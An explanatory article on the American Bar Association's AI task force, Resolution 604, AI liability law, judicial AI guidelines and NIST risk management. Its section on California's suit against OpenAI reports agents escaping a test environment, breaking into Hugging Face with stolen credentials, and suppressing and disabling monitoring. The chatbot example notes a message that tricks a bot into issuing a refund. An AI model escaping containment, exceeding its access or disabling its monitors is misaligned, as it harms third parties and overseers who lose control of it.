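# The American Bar Association's AI Task Force on AI Risk Management and Governance

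## The task force and the standing of its texts

The American Bar Association (ABA), founded in 1878, is the largest voluntary body of lawyers in the United States. A candidate for its leadership told the ABA Journal in 2026 that it had over 200,000 members. The course directory LAAC's *Trainings From* lists accrediting law schools and setting model ethical codes among the ABA's tasks. State courts and agencies, not the ABA, license and discipline lawyers. The ABA's influence depends on others using what it writes. States adopt their own rules of professional conduct, for instance, and courts have cited the ABA's ethics opinions as persuasive when interpreting those rules.

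From August 2023 to December 2025, the ABA ran a Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence. Much of its work dealt with lawyers' use of AI, and the rest with the wider subjects of AI governance and AI risk management. AI governance means the laws, standards and internal rules that determine how people build and use AI, and who makes those decisions. AI risk management means finding, measuring and reducing the harms an AI system may cause, and deciding who bears any remaining harm. For example, a law requiring lenders to disclose their use of software in judging loan applications would be part of governance, while a lender that tested the software for bias and bought insurance against discrimination claims would be managing risk.

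AI risk management and governance overlap. The governance tools described in the American Bar Association task force's first report, *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), include both laws and the "best practices" that public and private institutions publish. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report's chapters on governance and risk both mention the framework.

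The main events fit into less than three years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 6, 2023 | The House of Delegates, the ABA's policy-making assembly, adopts Resolution 604 on human control, accountability and transparency in AI |
| August 2023 | ABA President Mary Smith creates the task force |
| August 2024 | The task force releases its Year 1 report |
| December 15, 2025 | The task force releases its Year 2 report and ends; its work passes to the ABA Center for Innovation |

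### Why lawyers took up AI

The ABA's interest in AI predates ChatGPT. Its Science & Technology Law Section set up an AI committee in the 2007–08 bar year, and the House of Delegates passed two resolutions on AI before 2023. The first, in 2019, urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that arise when they use AI themselves. The second, in February 2022, urged governments not to use pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, unless the data behind them was transparent, public and validated. This was already a position on AI governance, since it mainly concerned what the state may do with an algorithm rather than how lawyers run their practices.

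The report attached to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) gives the reasons for going further. Organizations were using AI to screen job applicants and tenants, decide who gets a loan and inform bail decisions. Courts that hear disputes over such decisions need to know who is accountable and need records to work out what happened. The sponsors thought the moment was critical because companies and governments were moving quickly. Miriam Vogel, who chaired the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee and advised the task force, wrote in the Year 1 report that lawyers' clients already use AI in hiring, and perhaps in lending and diagnosis too. She added that their lawyers have to fit these tools to existing law on consumer protection, civil rights and finance.

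Another reason was that AI was affecting the legal profession itself. In early 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, passed all three sections of the Uniform Bar Exam. By June a lawyer had been sanctioned for misusing generative AI. The profession therefore approached AI both as a user with its own mistakes to prevent and as an adviser to other users, and the task force's agenda reflects both concerns throughout.

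### Creation, mission and members

The people behind Resolution 604 also started the task force. Lucy Thomson, a Washington lawyer and cybersecurity engineer, had worked on the resolution with AI experts from across the association and presented it to the House. She and a colleague, Laura Possessky, then raised the idea of an association-wide body with Mary Smith, who was about to become ABA president. As Thomson recalled in the ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*, they spent several months with Smith settling its scope and membership. Smith launched it at the ABA's annual meeting in Denver in August 2023, as one of her first acts in office, and made Thomson its chair. (So (2025), in *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report*, dates the launch to May 2023, but the ABA's own documents give August.)

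The task force's mission was to address AI's impact on the legal profession, including the ethical questions, to offer insights on developing and using AI in a trustworthy and responsible way, and to identify ways of addressing AI risks. Only the first of these is specifically about lawyers. The American Bar Association (2024) likewise told its technology lawyers that the remit covered AI's development, use and oversight "both within the profession and in society at large."

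The group began with 17 members, a 13-person advisory council and seven special advisors. By August 2024 the total had grown to about 50, many with backgrounds in computer science or engineering. The special advisors were prominent people from government, business and universities. Besides Vogel, they included Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security; Seth Waxman, a former Solicitor General; and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had measured how often commercial legal AI tools invent material. When the ABA announced the task force, Legal Dive quoted Chertoff on the dangers he wanted it to address, among them disinformation and the use of AI in "informational warfare," which are problems of national policy rather than of running a law firm.

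Working groups did most of the task force's work. Cynthia Cwik, a former partner at the law firm Jones Day, led the groups on governance, generative AI and legal education. Roland Trope, a New York lawyer, led the group on risk management and mitigation. He too contributed to Resolution 604, whose paperwork lists him and Thomson as contacts. Reva Schwartz, who worked at NIST, sat on the advisory council, and the task force opened its public program on September 28, 2023 with a conversation between her and Cwik about the NIST framework. Her involvement may help explain why the framework is so prominent in the task force's writing.

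### What carries authority and what does not

The ABA's texts on AI differ considerably in standing, even though they all carry the ABA's name and some of the same people worked on them.

Resolution 604 is ABA policy. The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force submitted it, four other ABA bodies co-sponsored it after votes of their own, and the House of Delegates adopted it. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023), Thomson told the House that experts from across the association had spent a year developing it. (The House is not the only source of policy. The American Bar Association's *ABA Policy Document Library* holds policies of the Board of Governors too.)

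Policy of this kind does not bind companies or legislatures. Resolution 604 "urges" action, first by the organizations that design, develop, deploy and use AI, then by Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators. There is no penalty for ignoring it. It also does not change the duties of ABA members, since a footnote in the accompanying report disclaims any effect on the rules of professional conduct. The sponsors planned to promote the resolution by sending it to members of Congress, state legislators and company executives, and they encouraged the ABA to use it in amicus briefs, which outsiders to a lawsuit file to inform the court.

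Adoption does change what the ABA can argue for in its own name. In the ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, the association's Governmental Affairs Office distinguished advocacy, on issues where the ABA has adopted a specific policy, from education on complex legal questions. In 2025 the ABA adopted a policy calling for federal legislation against the use of AI to copy people's voices and likenesses without permission, and based on its policy work it now supports the No Fakes Act, a bill in Congress. The task force, by contrast, helped to give members of Congress and their staffs a "crash course" on AI in 2024 and a webinar on deepfakes in 2025. Neither briefing included a request for a particular vote.

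Like the briefings, the Year 1 report is not ABA policy, though President Smith's opening letter gives it prominence. A notice on its fifth page describes its contents as "the opinions of the authors." According to the notice, neither the House nor the Board of Governors had reviewed or approved them, and readers should not take them for the position of the ABA or any of its entities. The notice adds that not all members of the task force were authors, so the report does not commit even the 50 experts named in it.

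The Governmental Affairs Office lists the Year 2 report under the ABA's education efforts, as a source of information and practical guidance that policymakers may also find helpful. Neither LawNext's detailed account of the report nor the ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report* mentions a vote on it by the House or the Board. The report therefore probably has the same standing as its predecessor, as informed opinion from within the ABA.

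The press has tended to blur the distinction. Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) attributed the Year 2 report's list of worries to the association itself. This confusion matters most on contested questions such as liability. Resolution 604 states the ABA's position on who is responsible for harm. The Year 2 report suggests that courts will settle many liability questions case by case, but this is the task force's forecast, and another group of ABA lawyers could publish a different one.

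### How much of the reports is about governance and risk

Nine of the 24 substantive pages in the Year 1 report cover risk management (five) and governance (four). The other 15 cover the legal profession and the justice system: four each on legal ethics and the courts, three on access to justice, two on AI tools in legal practice, and one each on generative AI and legal education. The governance pages draw partly on a chapter that Cwik wrote with Karen Silverman and Joseph Blass for an ABA book on AI published the same month. They give a brief overview of a changing field rather than a full legal analysis.

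The chapters on governance and risk management take up nine of the report's 24 pages, a larger share than the news coverage suggests. The ABA Journal's *How is AI affecting courts and law practice?* covers the report's treatment of evidence rules, judges' standing orders, lawyers' tools, ethics, access to justice and law schools, but omits those chapters.

The Year 2 report runs to 56 pages. LawNext lists eight subjects in it, two of which are governance and risk management. The others are ethics, legal education, the courts, legal practice, access to justice and AI's bearing on the rule of law. These subjects overlap. eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact* (2025) places the NIST framework under the rule of law, as a model for the trustworthy AI on which the rule of law depends, and So reports that the task force tied effective governance frameworks to the maintenance of democracy.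 The most concrete product of the second year was a set of guidelines for American judges on using AI in their chambers.

### The handover to the Center for Innovation

The task force was a two-year project, and the Year 2 report was its last. Accounts differ on what the ABA Center for Innovation has inherited from it. LawNext wrote that the Center is now responsible for carrying out the findings and recommendations, and So wrote that it will implement strategic goals based on them. The Governmental Affairs Office promised less in the ABA Journal, saying the Center will be "a central resource" where lawyers can find material and advice on AI.

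Joe Stephens, a public defender and clinical professor at Texas Tech, took the change as a sign of maturity. In Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), he argued that the job had become too big for one group and that AI was now part of everyday legal work instead of a special project. This is plausible for lawyers' own use of AI, where the Center had experience before the handover. It held its first AI and the Practice of Law Summit in 2024 and was compiling the ABA's *State AI Task Force Information*, a list of what state bars were doing, with the ABA's Center for Bar Leadership.

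The case is weaker for governance in the wider sense. The American Bar Association scheduled the Center's 2026 summit online for May 18 and 19, with panels, talks and workshops for lawyers, legal operations staff, technologists and firm leaders who wanted "safe, effective adoption of AI in legal practice." That covers risk management inside a law firm, but not obviously the duties of companies that build AI or the laws that legislatures should pass. The announcements of the handover name no successor to Cwik's working group or Trope's. The Governmental Affairs Office seems to be responsible for those wider questions for now. It plans to continue its advocacy and Capitol Hill briefings, and in 2026 it was still presenting the 2023 resolution as the ABA's policy on human authority over AI.

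## Resolution 604 on human control, accountability and transparency

Resolution 604 predates the AI task force by six months. Thomson and Trope helped the ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force bring it to the House of Delegates. The co-sponsors included the ABA's section for tort and insurance lawyers, and the sponsors recorded no minority views. In its Year 1 report, the ABA described the resolution as recommending "guardrails for the development and use of AI."

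Resolution 604 sets out three guidelines. The first is that developers should ensure that their AI systems are subject to human authority, oversight and control. The term "developers" includes integrators, suppliers and operators, so a hospital that runs a diagnostic system has the same duty as the company that built it. The second is that responsible people and organizations should be accountable for the consequences of their use of AI, including any legally recognized injury, "unless they have taken reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury." The third is that developers should make their systems transparent and traceable by documenting key decisions about the design and risk of data sets, procedures and outcomes, while protecting intellectual property.

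The resolution asks lawmakers and regulators to follow the same guidelines in legislation and standards. A company can treat the guidelines loosely, as good practice, but a legislature that copied them would have to define "responsible," "use" and "reasonable measures," because the resolution does not.

### Why responsibility depends on records

In the American Bar Association's report on the resolution, the sponsors insisted that responsibility stay with people and legal entities, because an injured person might have nobody to sue if a company could blame its software. American courts hear claims against people, corporations and other entities with the legal status to be sued, which a robot or an algorithm lacks because it is property.

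Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming AI. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, gives the example of Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity when a customer sought a discount the chatbot had promised. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument. The Year 1 report describes a 2024 Utah statute that limits companies' ability to defend themselves against consumer protection claims by blaming generative AI.

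Being able to sue someone is of little use to a person who cannot find out what happened. The sponsors quote the NIST framework's statement that "accountability presupposes transparency." They use "transparency" to mean telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and giving those it affects enough information to understand and challenge the outcome. Following the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, they do not generally extend this to source code or proprietary data, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand a decision.

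Traceability partly fills this gap. A court can order a company to hand over confidential records only if they exist, so the sponsors want developers to keep records as they work. These records are especially important for AI because engineers often retrain and update their models, so the system an expert examines during a lawsuit may not be the one that caused the harm. With records from the time, investigators can carry out root cause analysis, in which they establish what happened, trace why, and change the system so that the failure is less likely to recur.

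### An illustration: the résumé-screening tool

The sponsors give the example of a program that Amazon developed to review résumés but had to drop because it discriminated against women for technical jobs such as software engineer. The software had analyzed the credentials of Amazon's existing employees, who were mostly men. Deciding who was responsible would have been fairly easy, since Amazon both built the tool and meant to use it.

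Suppose instead that a vendor builds such a tool on an AI laboratory's general-purpose language model. The vendor trains it on one engineering firm's hiring history and sells it to another employer, whose recruiters read only the résumés the tool passes. The tool passes 120 of 400 men (30%) and 15 of 100 equally qualified women (15%). Women pass at half the rate of men, far below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign of hiring discrimination.

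The employer is the clearest party to hold accountable for this, because it used the tool to choose whom to interview. Federal employment law already allows claims over a screening method that disproportionately excludes women without a sufficient business justification, even if nobody intended that result. The vendor has duties under the control and documentation guidelines, but the accountability guideline may not apply to it. That guideline covers harm from an organization's "actions or use of AI systems," and a court would have to decide whether building and selling the tool qualifies.

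The laboratory might avoid liability under the component part doctrine, which the sponsors say in a footnote would apply to AI. Under this doctrine, the maker of a sound component is not liable for a defect in a larger product that someone else builds with it. The dispute would then be about whether the language model was sound. That would be harder for the laboratory to argue if the model already ranked women's résumés lower before the vendor trained it.

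The sponsors' list of decisions to document gives an idea of the evidence each side would need:

| Record | What the sponsors want in it | What it could show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Business purpose | Requirements, expected uses, human control over inputs and outputs | Whether the vendor meant the tool to rank applicants or to reject them unseen |
| Data | Types, quantities and sources of training data | Whether anyone noticed that the past hires were mostly men |
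| Risk assessment | Risks considered, including unintended bias | Whether the vendor thought about sex discrimination before selling |
| Cybersecurity | Risks of unauthorized access and tampering | Whether an intruder altered the model |
| Design | Main trade-offs, review of the code and model | Whether designers kept stand-ins for sex, such as membership of a women's society |
| Testing | Errors, unintended outputs and corrections | Whether tests compared men with women, and what followed |
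| Deployment | No detail | What the recruiters saw and which settings the employer changed |

The sponsors' list covers deployment in a single word, followed by a general instruction to respond promptly to risks found at any stage. This is a weakness because, when one company builds a system and another uses it, much of any dispute will concern what the user did, and the list gives an employer using the system little idea of what to record.

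"Reasonable measures" for the vendor might include testing pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, correcting any gap in the results and warning customers about any gap that remained. The employer might track pass rates and have recruiters read a sample of rejected résumés. Having a person approve the final interview list would not be enough, because that person would never see the women the tool had excluded.

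### Losses that nobody carelessly caused

The clause about reasonable measures resembles the negligence standard, which American law ordinarily applies to accidents. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant who skips a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

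Suppose an extra audit of an AI system would cost $300,000 and remove a 10% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss (P × L) is $200,000, which is less than the cost of the audit, so by Hand's test the company may skip it. If the loss then happens, the victims bear all $2 million.

Strict product liability can lead to the opposite result, because the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker took every possible care. The contrast is weaker for design defects, since many courts identify these by weighing a product's risks against those of a reasonable alternative, which resembles Hand's calculation. It is also unclear how much AI strict liability covers. The Year 1 report noted that courts were still hearing arguments over whether generative AI is a product or a service.

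Read literally, the resolution would let a company that took reasonable measures avoid accountability under either rule. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they assume in a footnote on components that product liability law continues to apply. But a legislature that enacted the clause word for word might give makers of defective AI a defense that makers of other defective products, such as ladders, do not have. The clause is stricter than negligence in another respect, because the word "unless" suggests that the company would have to prove its own care, whereas in a negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness. The exception appears only in the accountability guideline, so a careful company should still keep its systems under human control and document them.

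Under this clause, the victim bears a loss that nobody carelessly caused, unless insurance or a contract shifts the loss to someone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches to harm by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The first assigns blame to deter harm, the second offers companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosures, and the third compensates victims quickly from a no-fault scheme. The resolution's exception is closest to the immunity approach, but companies would not have to accept audits or disclosures in return. Only the no-fault scheme deals directly with victims who cannot show that anyone was careless.

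Strict liability for everything an AI system does would also protect them. The British Columbia Law Institute's project committee rejected this as the sole solution, according to the institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. The committee preferred to adapt existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, to balance the risk of harm against the benefits of innovation.

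### Should the courts settle it case by case?

In its Year 2 report, the task force returned to the question of who is responsible when an AI decision causes harm. According to LawNext, it asked whether responsibility lies with the developer, the data provider, the deployer or the person who relied on the output, but did not choose among them. It suggested that case-by-case court decisions, rather than comprehensive regulation, may settle many such questions, and predicted "new liability frameworks and increased litigation."

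Joe Stephens, the Texas public defender and law professor, objected to this in Bloomberg Government. He thought waiting could be risky because old ideas of fault and intent become harder to apply as AI acts more independently. Mark Geistfeld, who leads an American Law Institute project on the subject, also writes in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's opaque decisions, long supply chains and increasing autonomy, among other features, will raise "hard questions" for existing doctrine.

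Lior argues that existing tort law is flexible enough for AI, having already adapted to factories, cars and computer networks. She sees little difficulty when people misuse AI or when it simply malfunctions. Alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it, are harder because a defendant in a negligence case is generally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm, and nobody may have predicted the particular failure. Lior would therefore define foreseeability broadly. She reasons that companies know alignment failures happen, so it should be enough that the harm was of a general type they ought to have guarded against.

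Lior would also extend *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The "employer" of an AI agent would be whoever was best able to monitor and guide it, often the developer at first and the operator later, as use spread. If several parties shared control, the victim could recover the full loss from any of them. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a private errand, but she sees no equivalent for AI agents, because they exist only to carry out the functions people give them.

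This is a good answer to Stephens's point about intent, because a court can examine what the company did without deciding what the software meant to do. But it takes the law well beyond Resolution 604. Under *respondeat superior*, employers can be liable even if they were careful, so a company that took every reasonable measure could still have to pay. The doctrine also normally requires a wrong by the employee, so courts would have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. Existing law can adapt, but doing so involves the same choice between negligence and stricter liability that the resolution leaves unclear.

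Case-by-case development also has a practical drawback, because courts can develop the law only in cases that reach a decision. The resolution's appendix mentions a Michigan man who sued after a factory robot killed his wife. The case settled during the trial in 2021, so no jury decided who was at fault.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a case that may clarify what companies must foresee and which safeguards they need. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

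The suit rests on California law, not on ABA policy. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organizations lost, give up any profits from the practices at issue, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

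The complaint does not claim negligence, but its allegations resemble those in a negligence case. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that Bonta considered the attack "entirely foreseeable." According to Smalley, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that company officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. If California proves this, it will not need Lior's broad version of foreseeability, because OpenAI would have had specific warnings.

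OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report on the incident, an independent report it had commissioned and stronger safeguards across its research systems. The argument that other labs face the same challenge could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. Common practice also does not settle what is reasonable in negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them. Safeguards added after July may affect what a judge orders now, but they cannot show that OpenAI took reasonable measures beforehand.

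The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. Resolution 604's sponsors wanted traceability so that courts could reconstruct such incidents. Under the resolution's documentation guideline, developers should create records but have no duty to report incidents to a regulator.

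The case may not settle who pays for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted recklessly. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments." A Florida suit against the company could address the choice of liability rule more directly. The complaint, filed in June, includes both negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

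### Human oversight by judges, and of agents

The task force's working group on the courts applied human oversight to judges' use of AI. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines for American judges and their staff. The five judges and one research professor who wrote it presented it as their own consensus rather than the view of the ABA or the task force. Its basic rule is that AI may assist, but the judge alone has judicial authority and remains solely responsible for the decision.

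The guidelines list acceptable uses, including legal research with suitable tools, summaries of briefs, timelines, drafts of routine administrative orders, and checks on whether the parties have misstated the law. A person must check that whatever the AI produces is accurate. Dixon and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it, and about accepting an answer because it fits what the judge already believes. They also warn that an AI tool may give the judge information or arguments that the parties had no chance to answer. They advise great caution with tools that inform pretrial release or the consequences of a conviction, where the way developers trained and tested the tool is critical.

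Judge Scott Schlegel, who helped write the guidelines, said in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that courts can sanction lawyers for their mistakes or dismiss their filings, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." The article reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings containing errors such as invented quotations. The rulings dated from the summer of 2025, months after the guidelines appeared, and both judges later acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to prepare them.

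Verification is easiest when the tool does one thing. A judge can look up a citation or compare a summary with the brief. The Year 2 report noted that newer systems chain tasks together, and Stephens warned that lawyers without strong technical skills would struggle to supervise them. For example, an agent might search for precedents, select the relevant ones, summarize them and draft an order. Even if every citation in the draft is accurate, the judge may not know that the agent discarded the most important case when selecting precedents. The chance of an error also grows with each step. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole chain correctly only about 67% of the time.

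A supervisor can respond by approving each stage before the next begins, but this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Automatic monitoring takes less time, but it can also fail. Boone reported that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company in that position still has authority over its agents, as the control guideline requires, but may not learn in time that it needs to intervene. To exercise control in practice, it would also need logs that the agents cannot alter and a way to stop them that they cannot disable.

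## How the reports tell organizations to manage AI risk

Logs and stop controls help only if someone in the organization has decided to pay for them, check them and act on what they show. The task force's advice on these decisions is spread across both of its reports and starts with a way to sort risks.

### Two classes of risk

In its Year 1 report, the American Bar Association task force separated the risks of designing and developing AI from the risks of using it. Design and development risks include weak cybersecurity, loss of privacy, bias, and systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or unsafe. The risks of use include intellectual property infringement, unfair trade practices, fraud and disinformation. The task force also listed human oversight, accountability and transparency as risks of use, presumably meaning the harm from lacking them.

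The task force's privacy examples cover both organizations that develop AI and those that only use it. A developer that scrapes personal data from public websites may collect information on people who never find out and so cannot ask for its deletion. A company can use generative AI to search hundreds of thousands of emails and identify a whistleblower. The task force added that privacy law does not always cover such practices, and that companies may profit from breaking the laws that do exist.

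The task force described AI as both sword and shield in cybersecurity. Attackers can use it to produce convincing fakes and hack faster, while defenders can use it to flag unusual activity. The task force also warned that AI might eventually carry out attacks that people cannot yet envision, less than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Copyright fits the scheme least well. The task force listed intellectual property as a risk of use, but its main examples were lawsuits by Getty Images and *The New York Times* over the material that developers used to train their models. Users have copyright problems too, since a model's output may infringe someone's copyright, and the US Copyright Office does not regard works generated by AI rather than by humans as copyrightable. Users may also give away rights to what they type. Under ChatGPT's terms in 2024, OpenAI could use customers'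 input to "provide, maintain, develop and improve" its services. Customers could opt out of training but not out of the other uses, and the task force warned that typing in a trade secret might end its legal protection.

The two classes therefore separate risks by when they arise, not by who can address them. A business that buys an AI tool acquires the underlying model's flaws but cannot retrain the model.

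### NIST's seven traits of trustworthy AI

For a fuller method, the task force pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had directed NIST to produce. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic," so a hospital and a shop can both use it. NIST does not issue regulations on AI.

The framework lists seven traits of a trustworthy system. Suppose an online retailer of kitchen appliances puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders, refunds and products. A vendor supplies the language model, and the chatbot can look up customers' accounts.

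| Trait | Meaning | How the chatbot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does its intended job, consistently | It quotes the wrong refund period |
| Safe | It does not endanger people or property | It tells someone who smells gas to relight the stove |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from failures | A customer's cleverly worded message makes it issue a refund |
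| Accountable and transparent | People can learn about the system, and someone answers for it | Customers do not know it is a bot, and no manager handles complaints |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its output means | Staff cannot tell why it refused a refund |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects personal information and people's control over it | It reveals another customer's address |
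| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not produce or deepen unjust differences in treatment | It serves customers with imperfect English worse |

The Year 1 report lists the same seven traits but then misdescribes how they relate. It calls safety, security, resilience, explainability, privacy and fairness "subgoals of validity and reliability." NIST instead calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws them as the base on which the other traits rest. Accountability and transparency run alongside as a vertical box because they relate to all the others. (The task force did leave those two off its list of subgoals.)

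A company that treated privacy as a subgoal of accuracy might see nothing wrong with a chatbot that gives any caller a customer's address, as long as the address is correct. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is highly secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque. It asks organizations to balance the traits according to how they will use the system, which would make little sense if most of the traits served only to make a system more accurate.

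The Year 1 report also gives five principles of "responsible AI," which it draws from the many sets in circulation:

- Human-centeredness: AI respects people's rights and needs, including autonomy, dignity and privacy.
- Accountability: humans are explicitly responsible for what AI does.
- Safety and security: AI does not harm users or allow breaches and leaks.
- Transparency and explainability: those who supervise AI, and those subject to its decisions, can understand how it works.
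- Ethics and fairness: AI meets prevailing standards, even where the law does not require it.

These principles overlap heavily with NIST's traits, but they include accuracy only as a concept related to safety, while NIST makes it part of the base of its scheme. The task force presented the principles as a way to prepare for future regulation and admitted that they are "aspirational." It wrote that putting them into practice takes a mix of human processes and technical work to select, design and monitor AI, but it did not describe that work.

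### The four functions, applied to the chatbot

NIST's framework is built around four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, which break down into more specific outcomes. The Year 1 report doesn't explain these functions. It describes the framework as covering what risk means, how to measure it and how to evaluate where it will arise. That roughly matches mapping and measuring but omits who is in charge and what to do about the results. Lawyers who attended the task force's September 2023 webinar with NIST's Reva Schwartz may have learned more, since it covered the framework's real-world applications.

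**Govern** means setting up the policies and responsibilities that the other three functions depend on. *Govern*, part of NIST's playbook of suggested actions, recommends an inventory of AI systems that includes whom to contact about each one and what to do if it fails. The policies should cover systems bought from other companies. The retailer might put its head of customer service in charge of the chatbot, with authority to switch it off, and give customers a way to contest its answers. It should also decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate.

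**Map** means working out how people will use the system and whom it could hurt. The retailer might list false promises of refunds, leaks of personal data and dangerous advice about gas stoves. At this stage the organization also asks whether AI is the right tool. The retailer might decide to send every question about gas to a person.

**Measure** means testing for the risks on that list. NIST's *Measure* advises starting with the most significant ones and documenting any that the organization cannot or will not measure. Suppose the retailer asks the chatbot 500 test questions about refunds, and it wrongly promises a refund in 10 of its answers, or 2%. At that rate, 5,000 refund conversations a month would produce about 100 false promises. Honoring them at $60 each would cost the retailer about $6,000 a month, and it might have to honor them after the Air Canada case.

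Leaks are harder to measure. Suppose testers make 500 attempts to extract another customer's details and all of them fail. The true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6% (a rule of thumb divides three by the number of failed attempts). NIST describes a typical risk score as impact multiplied by likelihood. If five people a month try to extract data and a successful leak costs $200,000, the expected loss could be as high as $6,000 a month (5 × 0.006 × $200,000). That matches the refund problem, even though the testers never saw a leak. But the figure of five people a month is the retailer's guess, and the retailer should record it as something it could not measure before launch.

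**Manage** means deciding what to do about each risk and then watching the results. The retailer could have the chatbot quote the refund policy word for word and pass exceptions to staff. If a new test of 2,000 questions finds four false promises (0.2%), the expected cost falls to $600 a month, which the retailer might accept. To limit leaks, it could require customers to sign in and let the chatbot open only the signed-in customer's record, so that someone who tricked the chatbot couldn't get anyone else's. The retailer would repeat its tests whenever the vendor updated the model.

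As of August 2026, the web version of the framework carried a notice that a revision was in progress (NIST, 2023), and NIST plans to update the playbook afterward. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The 2023 version mentions diversity and inclusion in its guidance on who should take part in managing risk. Removing misinformation would widen the gap between the framework and the task force, which listed disinformation among the risks of use in its first report and, according to eDiscovery Today, called it a significant threat to the rule of law in its second. NIST's vocabulary is changing too, and its November 2026 draft report on security refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems (NIST, 2026). An organization that builds its policies around the framework should note which version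 it used.

### What a buyer can find out about a product

The retailer tested its own chatbot, but many organizations lack the time or skill to do so and depend on what others publish. Daniel Ho, the Stanford professor who advised the task force, considered this the central problem for lawyers. He wrote in the Year 1 report that legal AI was "remarkably opaque" and lacked the public benchmarks that had driven progress elsewhere in AI. He wanted law firms, bar associations, academics and technology companies to develop requirements for testing and disclosure.

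Ho's evidence was a 2024 study in which he and his colleagues found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it, so the figure includes much more than invented cases. They chose hard questions, such as those from bar exams and appellate litigation, so the rate on routine work could have been lower.

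Those numbers are now out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research tools and ChatGPT answered its questions accurately about 80% of the time, compared with about 71% for a group of lawyers. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so comparing them does not show how much hallucination fell. An error rate near 20% is still a good reason to check the answers, though the lawyers' rate was higher.

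The task force also planned to help buyers through Roland Trope's working group, which was reviewing the terms of service of generative AI products, along with documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a system's abilities, tests and known limits. The Year 1 report promised a white paper on the findings during the following year, but the paper seems never to have appeared. Neither So's list of the task force's main output nor the association's own summary in the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* mentions it.

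Others have done parts of this work. Shaaban, Luccioni and Birhane (2026) analyzed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view. They note that people must accept such terms before using a service, though earlier research shows that many do not understand them well. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST intends to pass a final draft to a standards organization. If developers adopted a common template, a buyer could compare two vendors' products directly. For now, the retailer's lawyer has to read each vendor's terms separately, work that the white paper would have reduced.

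### Insurance and vendor contracts

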